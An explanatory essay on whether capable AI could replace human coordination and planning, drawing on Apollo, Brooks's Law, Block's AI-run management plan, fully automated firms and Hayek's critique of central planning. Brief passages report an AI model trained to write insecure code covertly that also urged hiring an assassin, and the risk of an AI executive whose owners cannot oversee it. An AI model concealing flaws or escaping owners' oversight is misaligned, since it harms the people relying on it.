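# Would highly capable AI make human coordination and planning less necessary, and what would be lost?

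## What coordination and planning are, and why large projects have needed people for them

Coordination means making the actions of many people or machines fit together. It includes passing information, assigning work, settling conflicts and seeing that people keep their commitments. Planning means choosing aims and working out in advance the steps, their order and the resources needed to reach them. Until recently, only people could do much of either. Computers calculated schedules and carried messages, but people decided what the schedules were for and what to do when work fell behind. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, have put that division of labour in doubt.

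In their 1994 survey, *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, Malone and Crowston define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Two painters working in separate houses don't need to coordinate, because neither's work depends on the other's, but a plumber and a plasterer working on the same wall do, because the pipes have to go in first.

### What the coordinators of a large project do

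Project Apollo, the American Moon programme of the 1960s, had an enormous number of such dependencies. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back by the end of the decade. According to Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, NASA had 33,000 people in its own centres, 390,000 in industry and 10,000 in universities at the peak. More than 500 contractors worked on Apollo. The people who planned and coordinated this work did six things: they chose aims, scheduled work and allocated resources, passed information, aligned incentives, settled disagreements and answered for the result.

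Kennedy chose the goal of landing on the moon, mostly for political reasons. Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* recounts that NASA had included a lunar landing in its plans since the Eisenhower years, but Eisenhower did not want one. Kennedy did, after the Soviet Union put the first man in space and the American-backed invasion of Cuba failed. Engineers could then break the goal down into rockets, spacecraft and test flights. Malone and Crowston treat goal selection and goal decomposition as separate processes, and note that in computer systems people usually take the goal as given.

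Scheduling and allocation came next. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* explains that Apollo's managers treated cost, schedule and reliability as quantities they could only trade against one another. Kennedy had fixed the date and wanted the crew back alive, so cost had to rise. Time still ran short, so George Mueller, the head of manned space flight, decided to test the parts of the Saturn V rocket together on its first launch. Wernher von Braun's rocket team preferred to test them step by step. Mueller's decision saved a good deal of time, but it could have failed badly.

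Information had to reach the people who made such choices. The two Apollo spacecraft had 4 million parts and 100,000 drawings between them, and Low, the engineer who ran the spacecraft programme from 1967, concedes in *The Spaceships* that no single person could keep all the details in his head. Besides using the chain of command, NASA's head, James Webb, sent out personal consultants, whom he called "scouts", to look for trouble, but they did not catch everything. In 1965 the Apollo director, Sam Phillips, sharply criticised the work of North American Aviation, which was building the command module. His criticism grew milder as it passed through Mueller and Webb's deputy to Webb. Webb did not know that Phillips had written a report until it surfaced after a fire in the command module killed three astronauts in January 1967.

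NASA also had to get its contractors to want what it wanted. Grumman, which built the lunar lander, was paid its costs plus a fixed fee, so it earned the same fee whether it was early or late. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* describes how NASA moved the firm to a contract that rewarded it for meeting cost, schedule and performance targets and penalised it for missing them. Critics of such contracts said the haggling kept engineers from working on hardware and soured relations with industry. NASA's managers replied that the contracts put more responsibility on the firm. Both had a point, though NASA and Grumman deadlocked in the spring of 1965 and did not finish negotiating until December.

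No amount of information could settle some disagreements. NASA's engineers argued for months over whether to assemble the mission in Earth orbit or in lunar orbit, and chose lunar orbit because it saved the most weight. Kennedy's science adviser objected that it was too risky. The dispute went up to the President, who backed Webb. Lambright reads the dispute as an early test of who was in charge of Apollo. Most disputes were smaller and were settled at lower levels. After the fire, Low chaired a board that ruled on every change to the spacecraft. It met 90 times in about two years, considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. Low listened to the arguments, usually decided on the spot, and explained the decision in front of the people who liked it least.

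Somebody also had to answer for what happened. Webb replaced the spacecraft manager in Houston after the fire and made North American replace its head of space work. He then defended NASA before Congress, which considerably damaged his credibility there.

A machine could take over some of these six functions more fully than others. An AI system might draw up a better schedule than von Braun's office did, but people would still have to decide who picks the destination and who loses a job when a capsule burns. Similarly, Malone and Crowston note that a programmer can usually describe a program module's incentives easily and control them completely, whereas people's motives are complicated, and understanding them is a large part of coordinating people.

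### Why coordination costs more as a project grows

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, gave the best-known account of why more hands do not always mean faster work. Brooks (1974), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task and never talk to one another. That is true of picking cotton. It is not true of writing software, where each new worker needs training and where the parts have to fit. If every worker must coordinate separately with every other, then *n* workers form

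*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs. Ten people have 45 pairs and fifty have 1,225, so a group five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs to keep in step. For Apollo's 400,000 people the formula gives roughly 80 billion.

Brooks used an example to show how this affects a late project. Three programmers have four months to finish a job, but the first quarter takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, and the team has to divide the work again among five people. At the end of that month, well over seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month left. The project is as late as if nobody had joined. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's Law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," which Brooks himself called an outrageous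 oversimplification.

Brooks also reported figures from Joel Aron, an IBM manager who had compared nine large systems. Programmers who had very few interactions with one another each produced about 10,000 instructions a year, while those who had many produced 1,500. Talking cannot account for the whole gap, since harder programs probably need both more talk and more thought. Brooks raised much the same doubt about similar data from Bell Laboratories.

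Large organisations can function because most pairs of people in them never have to speak. In a simple hierarchy everyone except the head reports to one person, so fifty people need 49 reporting links instead of the 1,225 it would take to connect every pair. This structure requires managers, and how many depends on the span of control, the number of people one manager directly oversees. For an organisation with 4,096 workers, the textbook *Organizational Behavior*, in a table that O'Reilly publishes online, gives the number of managers needed at spans of four and eight, and the same arithmetic extends to wider spans. With *N* workers and a span of *s*, the number of managers is (*N* − 1)/(*s* − 1) whenever the layers fill exactly, as they do here.

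| Span of control | Managers for 4,096 workers | Management layers | Pairs among one manager's direct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,365 | 6 | 6 |
| 8 | 585 | 4 | 28 |
| 16 | 273 | 3 | 120 |
| 64 | 65 | 2 | 2,016 |

Narrow spans require more managers, who add to the wage bill, and more layers, each of which can delay a message or soften it, as happened to Phillips's criticism. Wide spans leave a manager less time for each subordinate. In a forty-hour week, a manager with eight subordinates could give each of them five hours. A manager with 64 could give each less than forty minutes, and would have 2,016 pairs of people who might fall out or duplicate each other's work.

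Theorists have long disagreed about how many subordinates one manager should have. Rogers (1972), in *Span of Control*, a US Army War College monograph, noted that classical management theorists usually put the limit between three and eight, but that later writers looked instead for the factors that make it vary. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* adds together managers' wages and the losses from delayed decisions, and concludes that spans should generally widen towards the bottom of the hierarchy. IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* reports that managers have been taking on more subordinates and firms have been getting flatter, but that firms differ too much for any universal rule.

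AI might widen the span. If software handled the reports and schedules that fill a manager's week, and a manager could then oversee 64 people instead of eight, the organisation above would need 520 fewer managers. That assumes paperwork is what keeps spans narrow. If managers spend their attention mainly on settling quarrels, making judgements and building trust, the reduction would be much smaller.

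### Firms, tacit knowledge and the problem of trust

Hierarchies are one way to coordinate, and markets are another. Markets coordinate through prices, which in the economist Friedrich Hayek's account combine scattered information. In 1937 Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all, and why one giant firm has not absorbed the rest. His answer was based on what economists now call transaction costs, the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. A firm does a job itself when that is cheaper than buying it in, and it stops growing when running one more activity internally would cost more than using the market. Lower coordination costs could therefore make firms smaller or larger. Malone and Crowston, writing about the information technology of the 1980s and 1990s, expected smaller firms that bought in more. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that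 AI agents could instead remove the human limits that have kept firms from growing. Which of them is right depends on whether AI lowers costs more inside firms or between them.

Some of what a coordinator needs to know never gets written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we know more than we can tell", and knowledge that people can use but not fully put into words is usually called tacit knowledge. Von Braun seems to have had something like this in mind with his "dirty hands" philosophy, which Bilstein (1974) describes in *The Saturn Management Concept*. It required NASA's engineers to keep building things in their own workshops, even after contractors had taken over most of the work, so that they could still judge what the contractors produced. Hadfield and Koh point out that artificial agents can exchange information almost instantly, while human communication is slow.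 That speed helps with anything that has been recorded, but it helps less with a welder's feel for a bad joint, unless a machine can learn that for itself.

The last difficulty, which economists call the principal-agent problem, is getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims when you cannot see everything they do. NASA met it when North American delivered stages of the Saturn V. Von Braun's engineers took every stage apart to look for defects, and production almost stopped. Webb told them to stop, saying, "We've got to trust American industry." One of the engineers then held up a rag and said they found things like that inside. American Spacecraft reports that the two sides compromised on spending 10 per cent of NASA's funding on in-house expertise, partly to keep a check on contractors. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility that designers could build AI agents with no inclination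 to shirk, which would make much of this checking unnecessary. But they also warn that nobody can yet be sure what goal an AI agent has learned. Anyone who argues that AI coordinators need no supervision is therefore assuming that the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what the people it serves intend.

### Two questions and three views

Whether AI could do the coordinating is a separate question from whether people would then have no need, or no reason, to do it themselves.

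Even if AI can coordinate and plan well, people may not do less of either. When trains made travel cheap, people travelled more, and eventually they built suburbs that depended on cheap travel. Malone and Crowston expected something similar from cheaper coordination, and they had seen a small case of it. One organisation used a computer conferencing system to help remove a layer of middle managers. Several years later, it had created almost as many new posts at the same grade for staff specialists, many of whom were helping to develop new computer systems. People may also have reasons to keep a task that a machine could do well. A country might let an AI system rank every possible goal for its space programme and still want elected politicians to choose one. Employers can also stop using people for work that AI can't yet do, if they dismiss managers in the mistaken belief that AI will replace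 them.

There are three main views on these questions. Dorsey and Botha's *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* argues that AI can do most of what human coordinators do, because a hierarchy is chiefly a means of moving information. Others argue that large projects will still need human judgement and a shared direction, meaning an aim that members have accepted as their own and expect one another to act on. The third view is that AI will raise output faster than organisations can check it, decide on it and use it, making coordination scarcer and more valuable.

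## The case that AI can run organisations without human coordinators

In March 2026, Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha published an essay arguing that companies no longer need people to coordinate them. Dorsey runs Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, and Botha, of the venture capital firm Sequoia, sits on its board. Munis (2026) noted in *Fortune* that the essay came weeks after Dorsey had cut Block's staff by 40 per cent.

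Dorsey and Botha argue that large companies kept their hierarchies because nothing else could carry the information, and that AI now can. They trace these hierarchies to the Roman army, which was organised in levels, from eight soldiers sharing a tent under one leader up to a legion of roughly 5,000 men. Commanders at each level gathered reports from below and passed down orders from above. On this account, the army needed so many levels because one person can manage only three to eight others. Prussia later added staff officers who planned and processed information instead of fighting. American railroads borrowed the military structure in the 1840s and 1850s, and modern corporations borrowed it from the railroads. Spotify, Zappos and Valve tried looser structures, but Spotify drifted back to ordinary management as it grew, many people left Zappos, and Valve's model proved hard to extend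 past a few hundred people.

Passing information was one of the six jobs that Apollo's coordinators did, so a machine that relayed it perfectly would still leave five to do. Block's plan covers most of those five, though often by giving them to people who are not managers.

### How Block plans to replace its managers

The plan starts with what Dorsey and Botha call a company world model. Block's employees work remotely, so nearly everything they do leaves a record in messages, documents, code or recorded meetings. An AI system would read all of it and keep an up-to-date picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the company's resources are going. Employees could then ask the system what they would once have asked a manager. In Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, a podcast interview about the essay, Dorsey suggests that board members could question it too, instead of waiting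 for quarterly slides.

A system like this, which reads every report, could have helped Apollo's managers. Sam Phillips had criticised North American in writing, and the system might have shown his criticism to James Webb before the fire. It would have helped less with worries that nobody wrote down.

A customer world model would do the same for the people who use Block's products. Block sees both sides of many payments, because buyers use Cash App and sellers use Square. Dorsey and Botha trust these payment records more than surveys, since people lie on surveys.

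Block would then stop designing most of its products in advance. Its staff would maintain "capabilities", such as payments, lending, card issuing and payroll, and an "intelligence layer" would combine them for a particular customer at a particular moment. If a restaurant were heading into a slow season, for example, the system would detect the pattern, put together a short loan with a suitable repayment schedule, and offer it through an interface such as Square before the owner looked for one. No product manager would decide to create that loan. If the system needed a capability that Block lacked, the failure would go on the list of things to build next, so customers' needs would largely replace the plans that product managers now draw up.

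People would fill three kinds of job. Individual contributors build and run the parts of the system. Directly responsible individuals each own a problem for perhaps 90 days, such as why a certain kind of merchant keeps leaving. They can draw on any team to fix it. Player-coaches develop their colleagues' skills while still writing code or designing things. Other staff currently report to the player-coaches, but Dorsey would like coaching to be an assignment with no reporting line.

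Under this plan, the company world model passes on information, while the directly responsible individuals allocate resources and answer for results. Customers' behaviour settles many disagreements. Botha says a product should win approval because more customers want it, not because its champion argues harder. But some disputes can't be settled this way, such as NASA's over whether to assemble its mission in Earth orbit or lunar orbit, because there are no customers to consult. The essay also contains little about incentives, and two people who can both take engineers from any team will sometimes want the same engineers.

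In Dorsey and Botha's proposal, people would still make ethical decisions, handle novel situations and decide matters where a mistake could destroy the company. They would also supply what the system can't perceive, such as cultural context or the feeling in a room. When the interviewer suggested that AI would make most decisions at such a company, both men disagreed. Botha said managers would choose what the company optimises, such as growth or profit per employee. Dorsey said AI would give people more context for their decisions, and that ideally customers would make most decisions through what they ask for. He also called reliable prediction by the world models "very much a research bet".

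### How flat a company could get

Dorsey told Sequoia that at most about five people stood between him and anyone else at Block. He wanted to cut that to two or three within the year and, ideally, to have all 6,000 employees report to him directly.

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, works out when that would be possible. In this model each worker takes up a fraction *c* of a manager's time, so one manager can handle a team of at most 1/*c*. AI reduces *c* according to

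*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the fraction before AI, *K* is the amount of AI the firm has, *γ* measures how well AI saves managers' time, and *f* is the attention each worker needs however good the AI becomes. As *K* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and *c* approaches *f*. If *f* is zero, teams can grow without limit; otherwise, no team can be larger than 1/*f*.

Farach's *f* stands for consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. Farach assumes this floor and does not measure it, but its size greatly affects the result. The table applies the model's limit to 6,000 workers and managers with a forty-hour week, counting the chief executive as a manager.

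| Attention each person needs per week | Largest team | Managers for 6,000 workers | Management layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 8 | 859 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 155 | 3 |
| 10 minutes | 240 | 26 | 2 |
| 24 seconds | 6,000 | 1 | 1 |

Dorsey's ideal would give him 24 seconds a week for each employee, which is hardly enough to read a message. But a company could save most of its managers' salaries without going that far. If everyone still needed ten minutes of a manager's time, 26 managers could do the work of 859, a cut of 97 per cent. So a company could remove nearly all its middle managers even if human judgement always remained necessary.

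Easier experiments would further reduce the minimum planning that people need to do. Dorsey says that his staff used to bring slides to meetings and now bring working prototypes, so they can explore several options and easily back out of a bad one. That helps with software, but not with dismissing 40 per cent of the staff, which a company can't try out first.

Companies may also need more senior people relative to junior ones before they need fewer. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model firms where workers refer hard problems to experts and AI makes confident errors that only someone with the right knowledge can catch. As AI improves in their model, the number of workers per expert falls at first and rises only later. When AI takes over routine work, for example, the firm needs fewer junior workers but about as many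 experts. Later, the better-qualified juniors it has hired pass fewer problems up. Xu and colleagues warn that firms that flatten their hierarchies too early could run short of experts when they need them most.

How long that stage lasts depends partly on how quickly AI's errors become rarer or easier to catch. Dorsey says that by December 2025 invented answers were no longer much of a concern in coding. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) also use a model to conclude that AI makes firms flatter. But they assume that a firm with AI can remove a surplus layer of managers without raising its costs, including the cost of added risk, which is much of what Block has yet to prove.

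### A firm with no human staff

Dorsey would keep thousands of employees, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company with none in his January 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can. He argues that people think too much about how clever each AI will be and too little about what many AIs could do together because they are software. He is only 25 per cent sure that his picture is roughly right.

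Patel's plan starts with copying AI workers. A company with one AI engineer as good as its best human engineer could run a million copies of it, each with the same skills, judgement and tacit knowledge. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, cannot oversee 200,000 employees himself, but an AI in his place could run as many copies of itself as Google had chips for. Those copies could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to its code and set the strategy for every product. Block's plan reduces the attention each worker needs, while Patel's increases the supply of attention so much that the limit on one manager's time hardly matters.

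A central AI, which Patel calls "mega-Sundar", would then absorb what the copies had learned, either from summaries or through direct changes to its internal settings. It would also produce smaller, specialised ("distilled") copies, such as a data centre operator with a deep knowledge of every component. The firm would spend heavily on the chief executive's decisions because they are worth the most. Patel thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for its AI chief executive. Before buying a rival, for instance, the AI chief executive could simulate how regulators would respond and then test a thousand alternative strategies.

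Patel also expects AI firms to evolve. A successful human company can't reproduce itself, because its culture and know-how depend on particular people. The owners of an AI firm could copy the whole firm, start the copies in other industries and keep the versions that did best.

Copying an AI is a stronger answer to the problem of tacit knowledge than Block's, because it passes on even what nobody can put into words. One AI would still have to acquire a welder's feel for a bad joint, but its copies would then have it too.

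Hadfield and Koh expect AI to lift some limits on firm size, such as slow communication and shirking, which seem to them intrinsic to humans. People might not even need to keep the final say. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of a chain of decision-makers, each of whom may correct existing errors or add new ones. Whoever has the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. For now that is probably a person, but it would be AI if AI's ratio became higher. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which leaving the whole job to AI worked better than combining AI with people. However, both the model and the experiment concern questions with a right answer, and many of the ethical decisions that Dorsey and Botha reserve for people have no agreed answer.

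Patel claims that a firm made of copies would have no principal-agent problem among its staff, since none of them would be pursuing a private interest. That is plausible if the original has the same goals as its owners. If it doesn't, all 30,000 managers copied from it will have the same flaw, whereas a human company that promotes a bad executive at least has other employees who may notice and object. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI to writing a contract, because neither designers nor lawyers can specify everything in advance. They cite a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code without disclosing it, which also suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin.

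Copies would also make the same mistakes at the same time. If a hundred managers estimate demand independently, their errors partly cancel, and the average of their estimates is typically off by a tenth as much as one manager's estimate. Averaging the estimates of a hundred identical copies with the same information would not reduce the error. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when shares lost about $1 trillion in value in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. A firm could reduce this danger by using several different AI models, but it would lose some of the unity that makes Patel's firm attractive.

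In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel also gives a reason to doubt that one giant firm would take over the entire economy, which would amount to central planning. He argues that a firm needs some outside test of whether its plans are any good, and in a market, profit and loss provide it. Without that test, a very large firm could get steadily better at pursuing plans that no longer matched what customers wanted.

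His other limit is how little the owners would know. The AI executive would know everything about the business, while shareholders would still know "roughly nothing". The principal-agent problem would therefore move from inside the firm to the relationship between the firm and its owners, where it would get worse. Profits would only partly help owners judge the executive, since a firm can make money for years by breaking the law or taking risks that have not yet gone wrong.

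### Larger firms or smaller ones

Patel expects automated firms to be much larger than today's, because AI would make it much cheaper to coordinate work inside them. But that depends on AI cutting the cost of coordinating work within firms by more than the cost of trading between them. Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) makes the same point about the telephone, which would make firms larger by lowering the cost of organising work at a distance, unless it lowered the cost of using markets by more.

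Suppose a carmaker spends £100 on coordination for each batch of seats it makes itself, and would spend £120 on finding and supervising an outside supplier. If the seats otherwise cost the same, it makes its own. If AI halves the internal coordination cost to £50 and cuts the cost of finding and supervising a supplier by a quarter to £90, the carmaker keeps making seats and may start making tyres. If AI instead cuts the internal cost by a quarter to £75 and halves the supplier cost to £60, the carmaker closes its seat factory and buys seats from a supplier.

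Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, give reasons to expect large savings in markets. Transaction costs are often the cost of human labour, and AI agents could do that work very cheaply. But cheap transactions can raise costs for other people. If AI lets everyone send a tailored application for every job, employers have to spend more on sorting through them. Shahidi and colleagues also recall that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which it largely failed to do.

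In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) predict that AI will break up firms in some industries and enlarge them in others. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for businesses that use AI agents, so they have an interest in the outcome. They start with the count of pairs that Brooks used. Connecting the software of fifty suppliers pair by pair means maintaining 1,225 connections, but fifty are enough if every supplier follows one shared standard. It then becomes practical to buy from many small specialists.

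Somebody still has to check the work. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking a task that involves *k* suppliers as

*bk*ᵍ + *dqk*²

The first term covers tests that the buyer can reuse from one task to the next. Because *g* is below 1, this cost grows more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term covers checks that the suppliers' work fits together, where *q* is the share of suppliers whose work must agree. *b* and *d* set the price of each kind of check. If *q* stays the same, going from one supplier to ten multiplies the second term by a hundred. Small specialists should therefore do well in research or marketing, where a buyer can judge each piece separately, and badly in settling payments between banks, where every record has to match. Klein and Wieczorek assume that *g* is below 1 and have not tested the model on data from firms.

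They add that firm size depends on how fast knowledge changes. In medicine, law and software, a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients, while a large firm bears the full cost in every field it covers. They expect firms in these fields to get smaller, and firms in logistics and manufacturing, where methods are more stable, to get larger. Even the fragmented industries could end up with a few powerful companies if whoever runs the shared standard starts to control prices and access.

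Hadfield and Koh see stronger forces pushing firms to grow. A firm can improve its AI agents using the data they produce as they work, then copy each improvement to every agent it runs. AI could also make it cheaper for one firm to run unrelated lines of business. In one model they describe, as these costs fall, the economy shifts suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. Klein and Wieczorek's specialists could use the same feedback within their own fields, so which view is right depends on whether what an AI learns in one industry is useful in another.

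Both outcomes would reduce the human coordination needed for a given amount of work. A large firm would need fewer managers, and small firms that dealt with one another through AI agents would need fewer buyers, brokers and contract lawyers. Klein and Wieczorek expect some people to remain employed because wrongly signing a large contract will do just as much damage even as computing gets cheaper, and customers will want someone to bear the loss. They think some mid-sized firms will survive by selling that accountability, with far fewer staff than they needed when they did the work themselves.

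## Whether AI could plan a whole economy

Even the giant firms that Hadfield and Koh think possible would buy supplies and sell products in markets. In a fully planned economy, one authority would instead decide what every factory made and who received it. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether that could work. AI has revived the argument because a main objection to central planning was that no planner could know enough.

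### Hayek's knowledge problem

Hayek gave the classic version of this objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Everyone who runs a business makes plans, so he thought the real dispute was whether one authority should plan for everyone or many people should plan separately. He thought the better system was the one that made fuller use of what people know.

Much of the knowledge that matters in business is about a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which machine is standing idle. A committee of experts might gather most scientific knowledge, but this kind is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Some of it is tacit, so a planner couldn't get it just by asking. Statistics wouldn't solve the problem, because statisticians have to lump together goods that differ in location or quality, and those differences can determine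 what someone should do with the goods.

This would matter less in an economy that never changed, where a planner could collect the facts slowly and draw up one good plan. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. When a supplier fails to deliver, somebody has to find another at once. He concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who sees the change first and knows what resources he has.

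The man on the spot knows little about the rest of the economy, but Hayek thought that prices gave him enough information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, so firms that can manage with less use less, and those that need it most keep buying. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Soon thousands of firms have adjusted without anyone collecting the facts in one place or giving an order. Hardly any of them know that a mine has closed, and they would have done the same if someone had found a new use for tin.

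### Solving the equations and obtaining the numbers

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a planning board could imitate a market. The board would raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything left over, until supply matched demand. By the 1960s Lange thought a computer could find the same prices in under a second. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes his description of the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Lange still did not want to abolish markets, because he accepted that some problems might be too large for any computer. Soviet leaders never tried the idea at full scale. When Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network for planning in 1962, they balked at the cost, which the Cosmos essay puts at over a trillion dollars in today's money.

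A small example shows what the computer would have to solve. Suppose an economy makes only steel and electricity. Each unit of steel takes half a unit of electricity to make, and each unit of electricity takes a fifth of a unit of steel. Consumers want 90 units of each. If *s* and *e* are the total amounts of steel and electricity that the economy must make, then

*s* = 90 + 0.2*e*

*e* = 90 + 0.5*s*

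The answer is 120 units of steel and 150 of electricity. Economists write the general case as *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *d* lists what consumers want, *A* lists how much of each good goes into making every other, and *x* is the total output needed.

A real economy would need an enormous number of these equations, and faster computers make them easier to solve. But somebody still has to find out that steel takes half a unit of electricity, a figure that differs between mills and changes as furnaces wear out. Lange had an answer to the computing problem, but Hayek's objection was mainly about obtaining the numbers.

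A test of planning can easily skip the harder problem of gathering the knowledge a planner needs. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in 15 simulated economies. The planner won every time, with an average harm score of about 0.10, against 0.27 for the better of the two markets. However, the planner could look up the table of inputs, and the firms could not. Hayek had warned economists that to treat such knowledge as given was "to assume the problem away". In a typical simulated economy, about 41 per cent of industries also had no firms in them. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result does not show planning to be superior.

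Planners may also misuse good information. *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI-run economy, attributes the failures of twentieth-century planning mainly to planners' inability to gather and process enough data. Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, a column for Project Syndicate, points to a case this cannot explain, the starvation of about five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could, which a better computer would have helped him do.

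### How AI could move decisions to headquarters

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can help obtain the knowledge needed for planning as well as do the computing. They start from the idea that no contract covers everything, so an asset's owner decides how to use it when the contract gives no answer. These decision rights affect how hard people work. For example, the manager of a café in a chain has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes if she owns the ovens, because she will still benefit from that effort even if she falls out with headquarters.

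Their simplest model has a headquarters and two managers. Let *v* be the value of a little extra effort by one manager when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. If headquarters controls both cafés and runs them together, the effort is worth *λv*, where *λ* measures the gain from coordination. If she works without headquarters, it is worth *αv*, where *α* measures how well she can manage alone. The parties divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each of them the average of what they would add over every order in which they could join the business. The part of the manager's reward that depends on who owns the cafés is then

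*λv*/6 if headquarters owns both

*v*/6 + *αv*/2 if each manager owns her own

Headquarters also has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if the first amount exceeds the second, which happens when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*

Suppose an extra day spent learning local tastes is worth £60, and the manager could get a fifth of that on her own. If she owns the café, she gets £10 + £6 = £16 for the day. If headquarters owns it, she gets £10 × *λ*. So control should move to headquarters once *λ* passes 1.6. If she could get half the value on her own, *λ* would have to pass 2.5.

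All this assumes that headquarters can use what the manager knows. If only she can use it, the ovens are worth nothing to headquarters without her, so she should own them however large *λ* is. This is Hayek's conclusion. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI changes this by turning local knowledge into something headquarters can own. AI can read old records, learn skills from recordings of experienced workers, and find patterns that no person would notice. A shopkeeper used to know which customer loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's analysts can now work it out from sales data.

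Headquarters must also be able to process all this knowledge. With *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K*, central ownership is certain to be better if the managers are alike and

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could each get a fifth of the value alone, central control is worthwhile only if *λ* exceeds about 4.8 when headquarters can keep track of 25 cafés. That threshold falls to 1.2 when headquarters can keep track of all 100. An AI that read every café's figures each morning could make central control worthwhile even if the gains from coordination stayed the same.

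Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, industries dominated by fewer companies, and less freedom for local managers. They find early signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the firm's co-founder, said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central staff came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest retailers had less than 15 per cent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent today.

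These trends began decades before the kind of AI the model is about, and mergers or cheaper transport could explain part of them. Figures on AI itself are more mixed. According to *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), public companies in the top 5 per cent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for businesses. But among adopters, larger companies used it less per employee. A company can also buy a chatbot for its staff without taking any decisions away from them.

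In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb argues that AI could just as well move decisions away from the centre. In a franchise, headquarters staff hold much of the tacit knowledge, such as how to market the brand and run the supply chain, while local managers follow a manual. AI could give an independent café owner the demand forecasts and stock control that once only a chain could afford. In the model, that would raise *α*. If a manager who could get a fifth of the value alone can now get three fifths, *λ* has to exceed 2.8 instead of 1.6.

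Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that headquarters' knowledge can also spread outwards, but they expect centralisation to prevail where the cafés' decisions strongly affect one another. The outcome depends on whether AI raises *λ* and *K* enough to outweigh any rise in *α*, and neither side has measured these quantities. Goldfarb also doubts that their model supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. A national planner could not buy flour at a market price or compare its profits with those of rivals, as a café chain can.

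### Knowledge that people create by competing

The Cosmos essay relies partly on tacit knowledge. In its main example, a business owner asks a bank manager for more time to repay a loan, and she senses that something is wrong from his posture, speech rhythm and past behaviour. The essay argues that AI could not replace her judgement because people would first have to choose which of these cues to record. But it admits that people once said similar things about driving, which AI can now do. A Cosmos Institute reader replied that predictions of what AI can't do "have not had a great decade". Tacit knowledge may slow a planner down but is unlikely to be a permanent barrier.

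It is harder to see how a planner could collect knowledge that does not exist yet. In *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translated 1968 lecture, Hayek (2002) remarks that holding a contest would be absurd if everyone knew who would win. Firms compete because nobody knows beforehand which products people will want or who can make them most cheaply. The Cosmos essay gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 even though the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People discovered they wanted one only when they could buy it, so a planner with perfect records of their earlier wishes would not have made it.

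The Walkman is a less clear argument for markets than it looks, though. Morita launched it against the objections of the rest of his company, much as a planner might overrule a ministry. A planner with capable AI could also experiment by making small batches of ten thousand new products, putting them in shops, and expanding production of whatever people bought. People's choices would create the knowledge without rival firms.

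But every experiment would need the planner's approval. If Sony had turned Morita down, he could have taken the idea to another firm or started one, but an inventor whom the planner turned down would have nowhere else to go. The planner would also struggle to judge what its experiments cost, because the materials in a failed product might have been more valuable elsewhere. In a market, other buyers' bids show roughly what those materials are worth to them. A planner could have its departments bid against one another for materials, but the more freedom it gave them, the more its economy would resemble a market.

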